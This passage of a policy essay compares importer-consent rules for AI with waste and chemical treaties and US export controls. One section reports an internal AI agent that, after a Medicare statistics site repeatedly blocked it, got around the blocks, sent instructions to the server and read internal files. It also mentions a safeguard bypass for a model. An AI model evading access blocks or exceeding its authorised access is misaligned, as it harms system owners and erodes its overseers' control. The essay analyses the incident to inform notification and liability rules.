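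Trajano comes nearer to prior informed consent by asking Southeast Asian states to require "meaningful engagement with regulators before market entry", risk assessments and safer image tools. Trajano wants them to agree on common standards because separate national bans could subject companies to different rules in different countries and push harmful content to places with weaker rules. The proposal does not ask the United States, where xAI is based, to enforce an Indonesian refusal.

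An American bill of January 2025 would have gone further than requiring consent, by prohibiting imports of AI technology from China and exports to it (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*). Gupta and Reddie (2025) objected in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill would stifle innovation and hurt the American lead it was meant to protect. By October 2026 the US government was relying on narrower measures, such as keeping Chinese models out of government purchases, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

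The best argument for a consent treaty is that the exporting state would help enforce the importing state's refusal. DeepSeek could tell Italy that European law did not apply to it, but it could not have said the same of a Chinese law requiring it to respect Italy's refusal. Indonesia's internet companies could not stop VPN users, but a provider with a legal duty at home to keep them out could also check phone numbers and payment cards. As with pesticides, this help would matter most to governments with few technical staff. Better-prepared governments may also struggle to judge a model. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most weaker at evaluating AI than at setting up institutions to govern it.

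The most serious objection is that an importing state's veto over AI could be used for censorship. Basel lets a state refuse waste without giving reasons, and few people outside the trade suffer if the refusal is unjustified. If an AI treaty copied that rule, the American government would have to help another government keep its citizens from using a chatbot that criticised their rulers. Requiring a safety reason, as Cartagena does, would reduce the problem, but governments can describe almost any unwelcome speech as a danger to public order. A treaty could avoid most of this by covering only abilities that are dangerous under any government, such as helping users break into computers, but it would then not have helped Indonesia over Grok's images.

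### Which trade rules would apply

A phone containing an AI model is a good, so the trade rules applied in the dispute over Brazil's tyre imports also apply to it. Hosted AI is more likely to count as a service under the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services. A government's duty under that treaty to give foreign companies access covers only the sectors it has listed. Many governments made their lists in the 1990s, and it is debatable whether a commitment on "data processing" from that time covers a chatbot.

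A government that has made such a promise cannot easily ban a service supplied from abroad. When Antigua and Barbuda challenged American restrictions on internet gambling, the Appellate Body held in 2005 that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero, which the United States had promised not to impose. It accepted that the ban could be necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. Indonesia could defend a block on sexual deepfakes on the same ground if it also acted against local tools that made them. Italy could have relied on another exception, which covers measures that protect personal data.

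Newer trade agreements may limit what a government can demand before it consents. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement forbids its members to require access to a program's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing or using the program. Regulators may still demand the code for a specific investigation. Whether model weights count as source code is unsettled, so an American developer could argue that Mexico may not require all foreign models to have their weights available for inspection before entry. Mexico could ask for safety test results with less legal risk.

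## Export licences for AI compared with importer consent

No treaty lets an importing state block the export of an AI model from another country, but exporting states can block it under their own laws. Governments have controlled the spread of advanced AI mainly through export licences, by which a state decides whether a controlled item or technology may go abroad. The licensing office does not normally need the agreement of the importing government, which may want the item, oppose it or know nothing about it.

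Export licences for AI and the Basel ban on sending hazardous waste from rich to poor states both override importing governments. The ban is meant to protect people in the importing states, whereas the licences exist mainly to protect the state that issues them.

### How an export licence works

Suppose an American company wants to sell AI chips to a data centre in country C. It may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, depending on the chips' performance, the country, the buyer and the intended use. If so, the company tells BIS who will receive the chips and why. BIS can approve the sale, approve it with conditions or refuse it. American law still applies to the chips after delivery, so the buyer may need permission to send them to another country or to pass them to another company in C.

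A company also exports technology when it sends a controlled file to a server abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so a company may need a licence to show it to an Indian engineer on a work visa in California, even though nothing has left the country. A consent rule based on territory would give India no say in that case. Published information generally needs no licence.

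### The Diffusion Framework of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, his administration issued worldwide rules for advanced chips and, for the first time, for model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, but could bring large benefits in trusted hands. A White House fact sheet (2025) added a commercial and political aim, that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

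The rules, in the text from BIS (2025), sorted buyers into three tiers by where they were and where their parent company was based.

| Buyer | Advanced chips | Weights of the most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States or 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No licence needed, on conditions | No licence needed, on conditions |
| In most other countries | Licence normally granted until the country reached its quota | Licence normally refused |
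| In China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at about 15,800 units, so the quota came to roughly 50,000 H100s. A government that gave the United States suitable assurances could have its quota doubled.

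Companies could avoid the national quotas by becoming "validated end users". A company based in the middle tier could seek a separate allowance for each country where it wanted to build. Each allowance rose to 5,064 million units by 2027, or about 320,000 H100s, more than six times the national quota. In return, the company had to accept American audits, give BIS a list of its customers, cut its ties to Chinese military bodies and use server rooms without windows.

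Companies from the partner countries could get a single approval covering data centres almost anywhere. They had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power inside the partner group and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States.

The control on weights covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It also applied to weights produced abroad on chips subject to American export controls. A Brazilian company that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to Argentina, and BIS would normally have refused.

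Published weights were exempt. BIS also did not control a closed model if its training had taken less computing than it would take to match the best published model, so the threshold for closed models would rise as published ones improved. It makes little sense to require a licence for a file that is no more useful than one anybody can download. But the exemption meant that a developer could publish an exceptionally dangerous model without facing the controls that applied to sending it privately to a single hospital in Poland.

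Providers could still offer hosted access from approved data centres, so the quotas limited who could own large amounts of computing power much more than who could use AI.

### Withdrawal and replacement

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration told its enforcement officials not to apply the rules and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rules. BIS formally repealed most of the Framework, including the control on weights, only on 19 November 2026.

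Meanwhile, the administration promoted exports. An executive order of July 2025 led to the American AI Exports Program, which selects and promotes "full-stack" packages of American AI technology (Baker Botts). The Commerce Department accepted proposals from April to June 2026 and aimed to decide on each within 60 days of finding it complete (Federal Register, 2026).

It also dealt with some importing states individually. In November 2025 the department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting conditions. A month earlier, President Trump had signed trade agreements with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam. The law firm Mintz (2025) reports that the terms were meant to secure minerals needed for AI hardware, and that Malaysia agreed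 not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals. Such talks give an importing government some influence, but Malaysia was bargaining over its own exports, not the safety of its imports.

Malaysia faced new controls despite the agreement. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS feared that buyers there would pass them on to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt, subject to reporting. A Malaysian company may therefore need a licence for chips that a qualifying American-owned competitor in Malaysia can install without one.

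The same rule covers Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. It requires a licence for chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of processing performance, about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The requirement applies even if the data centre's own government welcomes the business. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. Data centres that already had such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence.

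### Licences for particular models

In June 2026 the United States made its first known use of an export control on particular AI models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public, and the closely related Mythos 5 to selected partners, on 9 June. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The order led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone.

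The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls four days later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. The department kept the option to reimpose the controls.

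Other limits were less formal. OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. In July, CNBC's sources said the White House had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, although an official denied that it approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). A voluntary scheme lets developers show their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the review leaves out American open-weight models. This repeats the Framework's exemption but is harder to justify, because a government can stop the weights from spreading only before publication.

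China also controls AI exports. In 2020 it began requiring export licences for some AI technologies, including systems that recommend content to individual users. This gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes both governments as tightening their hold on the most advanced models.

China has also been a reluctant importer. In July 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to stay within American export limits. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia that month over alleged security risks and then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. They needed no treaty for this because they already controlled the buyers.

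### What the importing state loses under a licence

Under the Basel Convention, the exporter tells the importing state about the waste, whereas under an export licence the exporter tells its own government about the buyer. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test the model's safeguards. Importing states such as Indonesia and Kenya had no right to the results.

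The licensing state knows things that the importing state may not. For example, its intelligence agencies may have learned that a data centre's owner is a front for someone else, and they may be unwilling to share the evidence. A consent rule could not easily replace that knowledge, because the importing state would judge the buyer on what the buyer chose to reveal.

If BIS does not answer a licence application for chips, the chips stay where they are, as waste does under Basel. Hosted models, by contrast, have so far been available unless the government intervenes. Anthropic released Fable 5 without a licence, and the model stayed available until the government stepped in. The importing state's silence has no effect in either case.

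An exporting state can enforce a refusal more easily than an importing one, because its officials can act against a few suppliers before anything leaves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that many of the steps in making advanced chips are each done by only one to three companies. Still, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026)). Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that, for models whose developers have published the weights, controls can work only at the right "chokepoints".

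The June order shows how a licence can shut out willing importers. Users in dozens of countries lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks over a risk that their governments had not been asked to judge.

Export licensing can also allow a sale that people in the importing country would reject. The Framework gave people abroad some protection by requiring validated end users to prevent their chips from being used to support censorship or unlawful surveillance. But a police force in a partner country could have bought chips without a licence for a face-recognition system that most residents opposed. Importer consent would not have helped those residents either, because the government giving consent would also have been the buyer.

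Requiring the importing country's consent would add little for a private data centre, which already needs land, electricity and permits from that country. It would matter more for model weights and hosted services, which can arrive without any of these.

### Security, exclusion and dependence

The best argument for leaving the decision with the exporting state is that some of the danger may return to it. Suppose thieves copy a model from a poorly guarded server in C, the importing state, and use it to attack hospitals in A, the exporting state. C's consent does not protect the patients in A, because C has the authority to accept risks only on behalf of its own people.

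That argument justifies giving A a veto, but not every use of it. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It warned that applying the June standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the letter gave no details, so neither the company nor foreign governments had anything to check.

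Importing states have complained about being excluded. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the Framework's partners, so Poland and Portugal faced quotas that Germany did not, even though chips could otherwise move freely within the single market. The European Commission objected on the day the Framework was announced.

They have also complained about being dependent on the United States. Sobhan reports that after the June order, some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. Their complaint has some basis, since both the Biden and Trump administrations openly wanted other countries to rely on American technology. A country that relies on it has to trust every future American government as well as the present one.

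Licensed transfer to partner states is a possible compromise. The Framework offered a version of this, with larger quotas for governments that gave assurances. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of the most powerful AI. A published standard would give Poland a goal to work towards, which the Framework's list did not. But certification would end the exclusion only if exporting states promised to supply every certified state, and the United States has shown little sign of giving up its discretion.

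### Requiring both approvals

A two-key rule would allow a transfer only if both the exporting and the importing state approved it. The Basel Convention already works much like this, because the exporting state must also refuse to ship waste that would be treated unsoundly. For AI, the exporting state would base its decision mainly on its own security.

Suppose a developer in A has a closed model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and offers to install it in C so that hospitals and power companies there can repair their systems. Two organisations in C could host it. The first is a data centre owned by a company from A. It is well guarded, but the developer could read the results and switch the model off. The second is a public university, which would keep the results in C but has weak security.

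A worries about theft, while C worries about foreign control. A foreign company that could read the results would have a list of weak points in C's hospitals.

| Host | If only A decides | If only C decides | If both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre owned by a company from A | Approved | Refused | No transfer |
| Public university | Refused | Approved | No transfer |

Under either state's rule alone, the hospitals get the model. Under the two-key rule, they get nothing unless the governments negotiate. The governments might agree on the university, with guards and audits that satisfy A, no developer access to the results, and a promise of notice before any shutdown. This would be better for each state than what the other would have chosen alone.

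C would negotiate from a weaker position than A, because if the talks fail, A loses a sale while C's hospitals stay exposed to attack. C's government could end up accepting the foreign data centre after all, for much the same reason that Guinea-Bissau first accepted the waste. If an adequate open-weight model exists, C's position is stronger, because the university can download it without either government's approval. But that transfer would then fall outside the two-key rule.

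Requiring the importing state's consent as well as an export licence can only reduce the number of transfers. It would help a state that wants to refuse a model the exporting state is willing to license, but it would not address Poland's complaint about quotas or help the users who lost access to Fable 5. Addressing those complaints would require limits on the exporting state's power to refuse, such as a duty to give reasons or a right of appeal.

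The Framework contained something close to a requirement for importer consent. A company from a middle-tier country could become a validated end user only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, which either government could end. The importing state could thus withdraw its general agreement, but it could not approve or reject individual data centres. Under the rules, the company "may" lose its status after such a withdrawal, and BIS would still have made the final decision.

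## Harm to third states whose consent is not sought

A government that agrees to import a hazard has authority to accept the risk only for its own people. If the hazard can spread, a transfer may comply with every rule of prior informed consent and still harm a third state.

Suppose an importing state gains $10 million from a transfer, expects to lose $2 million, and exposes other states to an expected loss of $30 million. The importing state consents because it expects a net gain of $8 million. The expected net loss to the world is $22 million, not counting what the exporter earns. Better notices or more chemists in the ministry would not change the decision, because the officials have judged their own country's interest correctly.

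The other states could pay the importer to refuse. Any sum above 8 would persuade it, and they would avoid a loss of 30. But the exporter could then approach another country, which would also want to be paid. By the fourth payment, the other states would have spent more than the 30 they stood to lose.

### One willing importer

Most governments might refuse such a transfer without being paid to. Suppose an exporter can approach 50 states, each of which independently has a 95 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 refuse is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8 per cent, so the exporter has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that accepts. For a 90 per cent chance that all 50 refuse, each state would need about a 99.8 per cent chance of refusing.

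How much this matters depends on the hazard. On average, two or three of the 50 states accept. If each of them takes one shipload of waste, the refusals keep out 95 per cent of the waste, unless exporters redirect the refused loads to the states that accept. But if the hazard can multiply, a single acceptance may do nearly as much harm as 50 would.

Governments do not decide independently, because they read the same scientific advice and copy their neighbours. This makes it more likely that they all refuse. If all 50 followed one expert panel, the chance that they all refuse would be 95 per cent. But exporters can start with the governments most likely to agree, and offer more money if those refuse.

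Philosophers call a related problem the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the one that most underestimates the harm tends to decide for everybody. This can happen even if every government cares about the whole world and makes only honest mistakes.

### Buried waste and travelling pollutants

Importer consent works fairly well for buried waste. If Guinea-Bissau had taken its 15 million tons, the people living around the pits would probably have suffered most of the damage, and other countries would have lost far less than 30. The main exception is a dump that leaks into a shared river. Article 13 of the Basel Convention requires parties to ensure that other states are told immediately of an accident, during shipment or disposal, that is likely to endanger them, but it gives those states no say beforehand.

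Some chemicals do much of their harm far from where people use them. The insecticide DDT and the industrial chemicals called PCBs break down slowly, travel through air and water, and build up in the fat of fish, seals and whales. Inuit communities that never used these chemicals have absorbed them through their food. An exporter could have obtained consent from every country that bought DDT without anyone consulting the people of the Arctic.

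The Stockholm Convention of May 2001 therefore restricts production and use worldwide. It initially covered 12 substances and now has 186 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The United States is not a party. A scientific committee checks whether a proposed chemical persists, accumulates in living things, causes harm and travels long distances. A half-life in air of more than two days is one sign that it can travel that far. Parties may import a listed chemical only for a use the treaty still permits or for sound disposal, so a government's consent cannot make any other shipment lawful.

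A worldwide rule has to deal with local needs in some other way, and the Stockholm Convention uses exemptions. Countries may still use DDT against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In 2025 the parties reopened their decision on UV-328, a plastics additive, to allow its use in aircraft sealants. Many delegates insisted that this must not become a precedent. Exemptions can weaken the treaty, but the other parties at least take part in deciding them.

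The process is slow. The committee reviewed short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, for ten years before it recommended listing them. The parties discussed a system for checking compliance from their first conference onward but agreed on one only in 2023.

### Modified organisms and gene drives

The Cartagena Protocol relies on the importing state's consent even though living modified organisms can cross borders by themselves. Under the Protocol's text, that state considers mainly the risks within its own territory. Article 10(6), in the version from the Centre for International Law, lets it refuse an import as a precaution against possible harm "in the Party of import". Article 16 applies the same territorial limit to the measures it requires against risks found in an assessment.

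Two further rules give other states some protection. Article 16(3) requires each party to take measures to prevent organisms from crossing borders unintentionally, such as a mandatory risk assessment before their first release. Under Article 17, a party must notify potentially affected states as soon as it knows of a release on its territory, if the organism could cross the border and is likely to do significant harm there. The notice should describe the organism, the release and any known ways to manage the risk. The party must also immediately consult those states about how to respond.

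These duties extend to states outside the Protocol. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, 133 of the 171 parties had named a contact point for such notices by 2020, up from 71 of 161 in the earlier baseline. But a neighbour notified after the release can only prepare for the organism and cannot refuse it.

Engineered gene drives are the hardest case for this arrangement. An animal normally passes a given version of a gene to about half its young, but a gene drive passes to nearly all of them. In a common design, the drive cuts the matching chromosome inherited from the other parent, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it.

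Suppose each pair of mosquitoes leaves two surviving young. If one mosquito carries an ordinary modified gene that neither helps nor harms it, there will be about one carrier in each later generation. With a perfect gene drive, the number of carriers doubles each generation while they are rare, reaching about a thousand after ten generations.

Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa. If C releases such mosquitoes near its border with D, they will probably reach D whether or not its government wants them. If scientists in C made the drive themselves, nothing has been imported, so the Protocol's consent procedure does not apply even to C. It is unclear whether Article 17 covers the mosquitoes' arrival in D, because the article was written for "unintentional" movements and C's scientists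 may have expected the drive to spread.

D may welcome the mosquitoes, however. If C would gain 10 from the release and its neighbours 30, giving D a veto could deprive the region of a total gain of 40. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments to seek, where appropriate, the consent or approval of indigenous peoples and local communities that a gene drive might affect, but did not make a release conditional on the agreement of neighbouring governments.

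### Copied models and attacks from consenting states

Among the ways an AI model can reach a country, a transfer of its weights is most like a gene drive, because one copy can become thousands. Suppose A and C both approve the transfer of a closed model to C, as the two-key rule would require. Thieves then copy the weights from C's data centre and use the model to extort money from hospitals in D. Because D had no say in the transfer, it has to rely on A to insist on good security for A's own reasons.

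The attackers may not need to steal anything. A gang in C could write convincing fraudulent messages to pensioners in D using a hosted chatbot that C has approved. C gets most of the chatbot's benefit, while the victims are abroad. This case is easier to deal with than copied weights because the provider can close the gang's accounts if it detects the fraud, but C's consent does nothing to make that happen.

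### The Medicare breach

An AI agent can also harm a country when no state has imported the agent. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) describes how, on 18 June 2026, OpenAI's researchers used an internal model to study public spending on medicines. The agent tried to get information from a website of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After the site repeatedly blocked it, the agent got around the blocks and obtained non-public files.

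The agent got into the Medicare server by sending instructions through the site's public reporting page, which the server carried out without requiring a password. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, reports that the agent had already failed to get non-public data from another government body. On the Medicare server, it read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information.

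According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI said the breach occurred while it was training an internal model without the safeguards of its public products. A rule requiring Australia's consent before OpenAI offered a model to Australians would therefore not have applied. A broader rule might require consent before an agent acts on computers in Australia, but a workable version would probably have given general consent for agents to read public websites. The researchers had set an ordinary research task, and the harm came from the way the agent carried it out.

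Prompt notice would have been more useful, but Australia did not get it. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. It used an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the message about a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

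A duty like the one in Article 17 fits this case better than a consent rule because it applies once someone knows that a hazard has escaped. But an exact copy would have done little for Australia. Article 17 binds governments, whereas here the developer had the information. It also covers only releases likely to do significant harm, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the breach's direct effects minor. An AI version would need to bind the developer and cover any unauthorised access, since a system's owner can usually judge the damage better than the company whose agent broke in.

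### Harms that stay in the importing country

Many harms from AI fall mainly on the country that uses it. If a ministry buys a system that wrongly stops people's welfare payments, its own citizens go without money. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice in a language few foreigners speak mostly harms people at home. In such cases the loss of 30 to others almost disappears, and the importing government has the authority to decide. It probably also knows more than foreign officials about its own hospitals and benefit rules.

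Sexual images like those that led Indonesia to block Grok can harm people both inside and outside the importing state. Many of the victims were probably Indonesian, but a user in Jakarta can just as easily make such an image of a woman in Manila.

A single model may cause both kinds of harm. With a hosted model, the importing state could decide whether schools may use it as a tutor, while an international rule restricted its ability to attack computers. The provider could enforce both by controlling what users in each place can do. This division works much less well for downloadable weights, because anyone who has them for tutoring can try to use the model's other abilities.

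### Asking every affected state

Requiring the consent of every state that a transfer might harm would stop the transfer in the first example, but it would also stop many good ones. Suppose a transfer would benefit the world, and each of 50 affected states independently has a 95 per cent chance of approving it. The chance that all of them approve is again about 8 per cent.

| Who must agree? | Chance that the harmful transfer goes ahead | Chance that the beneficial transfer goes ahead |
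|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 50 states | 92% | Almost 100% |
| All 50 states | Almost zero | 8% |
| More than half of them | Almost zero | Almost 100% |

A state that doesn't fear the hazard may also hold out, to get money or a concession on another matter in exchange for its signature. Under the Rotterdam Convention's consensus rule, a few states can easily block a decision. In 2025, two parties blocked the Central and Eastern European nominations for the Basel Convention's bureau, the small group of officers that helps run its conferences, and the conference elected nobody from that region.

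For AI weights, nearly every country might count as affected. If all 193 members of the United Nations had to agree, and each had a 95% chance of agreeing, a developer would get permission about once in 20,000 attempts.

Majority approval does much better in the table, partly because the example gives every state the same stake and good judgement. In practice, 26 states that each gain a little could outvote 24 that each lose a lot. Parties to the Stockholm Convention can list a chemical by a three-quarters vote if they cannot reach consensus, and in 2015 they voted to list pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, over India's opposition. A party can still opt out of a new listing, which makes losing a vote easier to accept, but the pollutant may continue to spread from that party's territory.

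A regional vote could work for gene drives. The Cartagena Protocol already permits regional agreements, and a group of West African states could decide together whether to allow a gene drive in a mosquito species that lives in all of them. They would still have to consider neighbours outside the group if the species' range extended further. Copied AI model weights are not confined to a geographic range, so it is hard to say which region should vote on them.

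### Common minimum standards

States could instead agree on precautions that everyone handling the hazard must take, whether or not anything crosses a border. For AI, these might include guarding the weights of dangerous models, testing agents in isolation before giving them internet access, and reporting break-ins within days. Third states would get some protection from every transfer without having to examine it. An importing state could still refuse a model that met the standards.

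Such standards would have to cover more than exports and finished products. OpenAI's agent was still in training at the time of the Medicare breach, so a rule that applied only when a company released or exported a model would not have covered it.

Under standards, as under importer consent, a single country outside the agreement may be enough to cause the harm. Members could refuse to trade with outsiders, as Basel's parties do with hazardous waste, but that threat would work only against a country that needed their chips or their customers. The ten-year review under the Stockholm Convention also suggests that governments would struggle to keep a negotiated list of dangerous AI abilities up to date. They would probably find it easier to agree on duties such as security and reporting, which do not depend on predicting what the next model can do.

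### Making someone pay

Liability leaves the importing state free to decide but makes someone pay for the harm to others. For simplicity, this paragraph treats the importing state and its company as one party. In the original example, they would refuse the transfer if they expected to pay more than 8 of the 30 in harm. Even a 27 per cent chance of paying in full would be enough to deter them. But if they could never pay more than 6, they would still gain at least 2 and would accept the transfer.

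The Basel parties adopted a liability protocol in December 1999. It would make the exporter liable for damage without proof of fault until the disposal company takes possession of the waste, and the disposal company liable after that. A third state that joined could claim for damage on its own territory. However, the protocol would stop applying once disposal is complete, so it would not cover a finished landfill that leaked into a neighbour's river 20 years later. The protocol needed 20 ratifications to take effect and still lacked them more than two decades after adoption.

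The Cartagena Protocol left liability rules for later. Article 27 only required the parties to start work on them at their first meeting and to try to finish within four years. They took more than six, and the resulting Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol of 2010 took effect in 2018. It covers damage to biodiversity from modified organisms that have crossed a border, even by accident.

Under the supplementary protocol, the country that suffers the damage identifies the operator responsible, which may be the developer, the exporter or the permit holder, and requires it to contain the damage and restore what it can. If the operator does nothing, the government can do the work and claim the cost. D could therefore act against the developer of a harmful gene drive whether or not C had approved the release. But D might have trouble collecting the money if the developer had no assets there,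 and removing the drive from the wild might be impossible however much was spent.

Australia is planning to use its own law against foreign AI developers. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify the government quickly of cybersecurity incidents. A government review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken existing law.

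Such laws would give a developer a reason to protect Australian computers even if no Australian used its model. They should have some effect on OpenAI, which has customers in Australia and sent an executive to appear before the Australian parliament, but much less on a gang running stolen weights from a country that refuses to hand over suspects.
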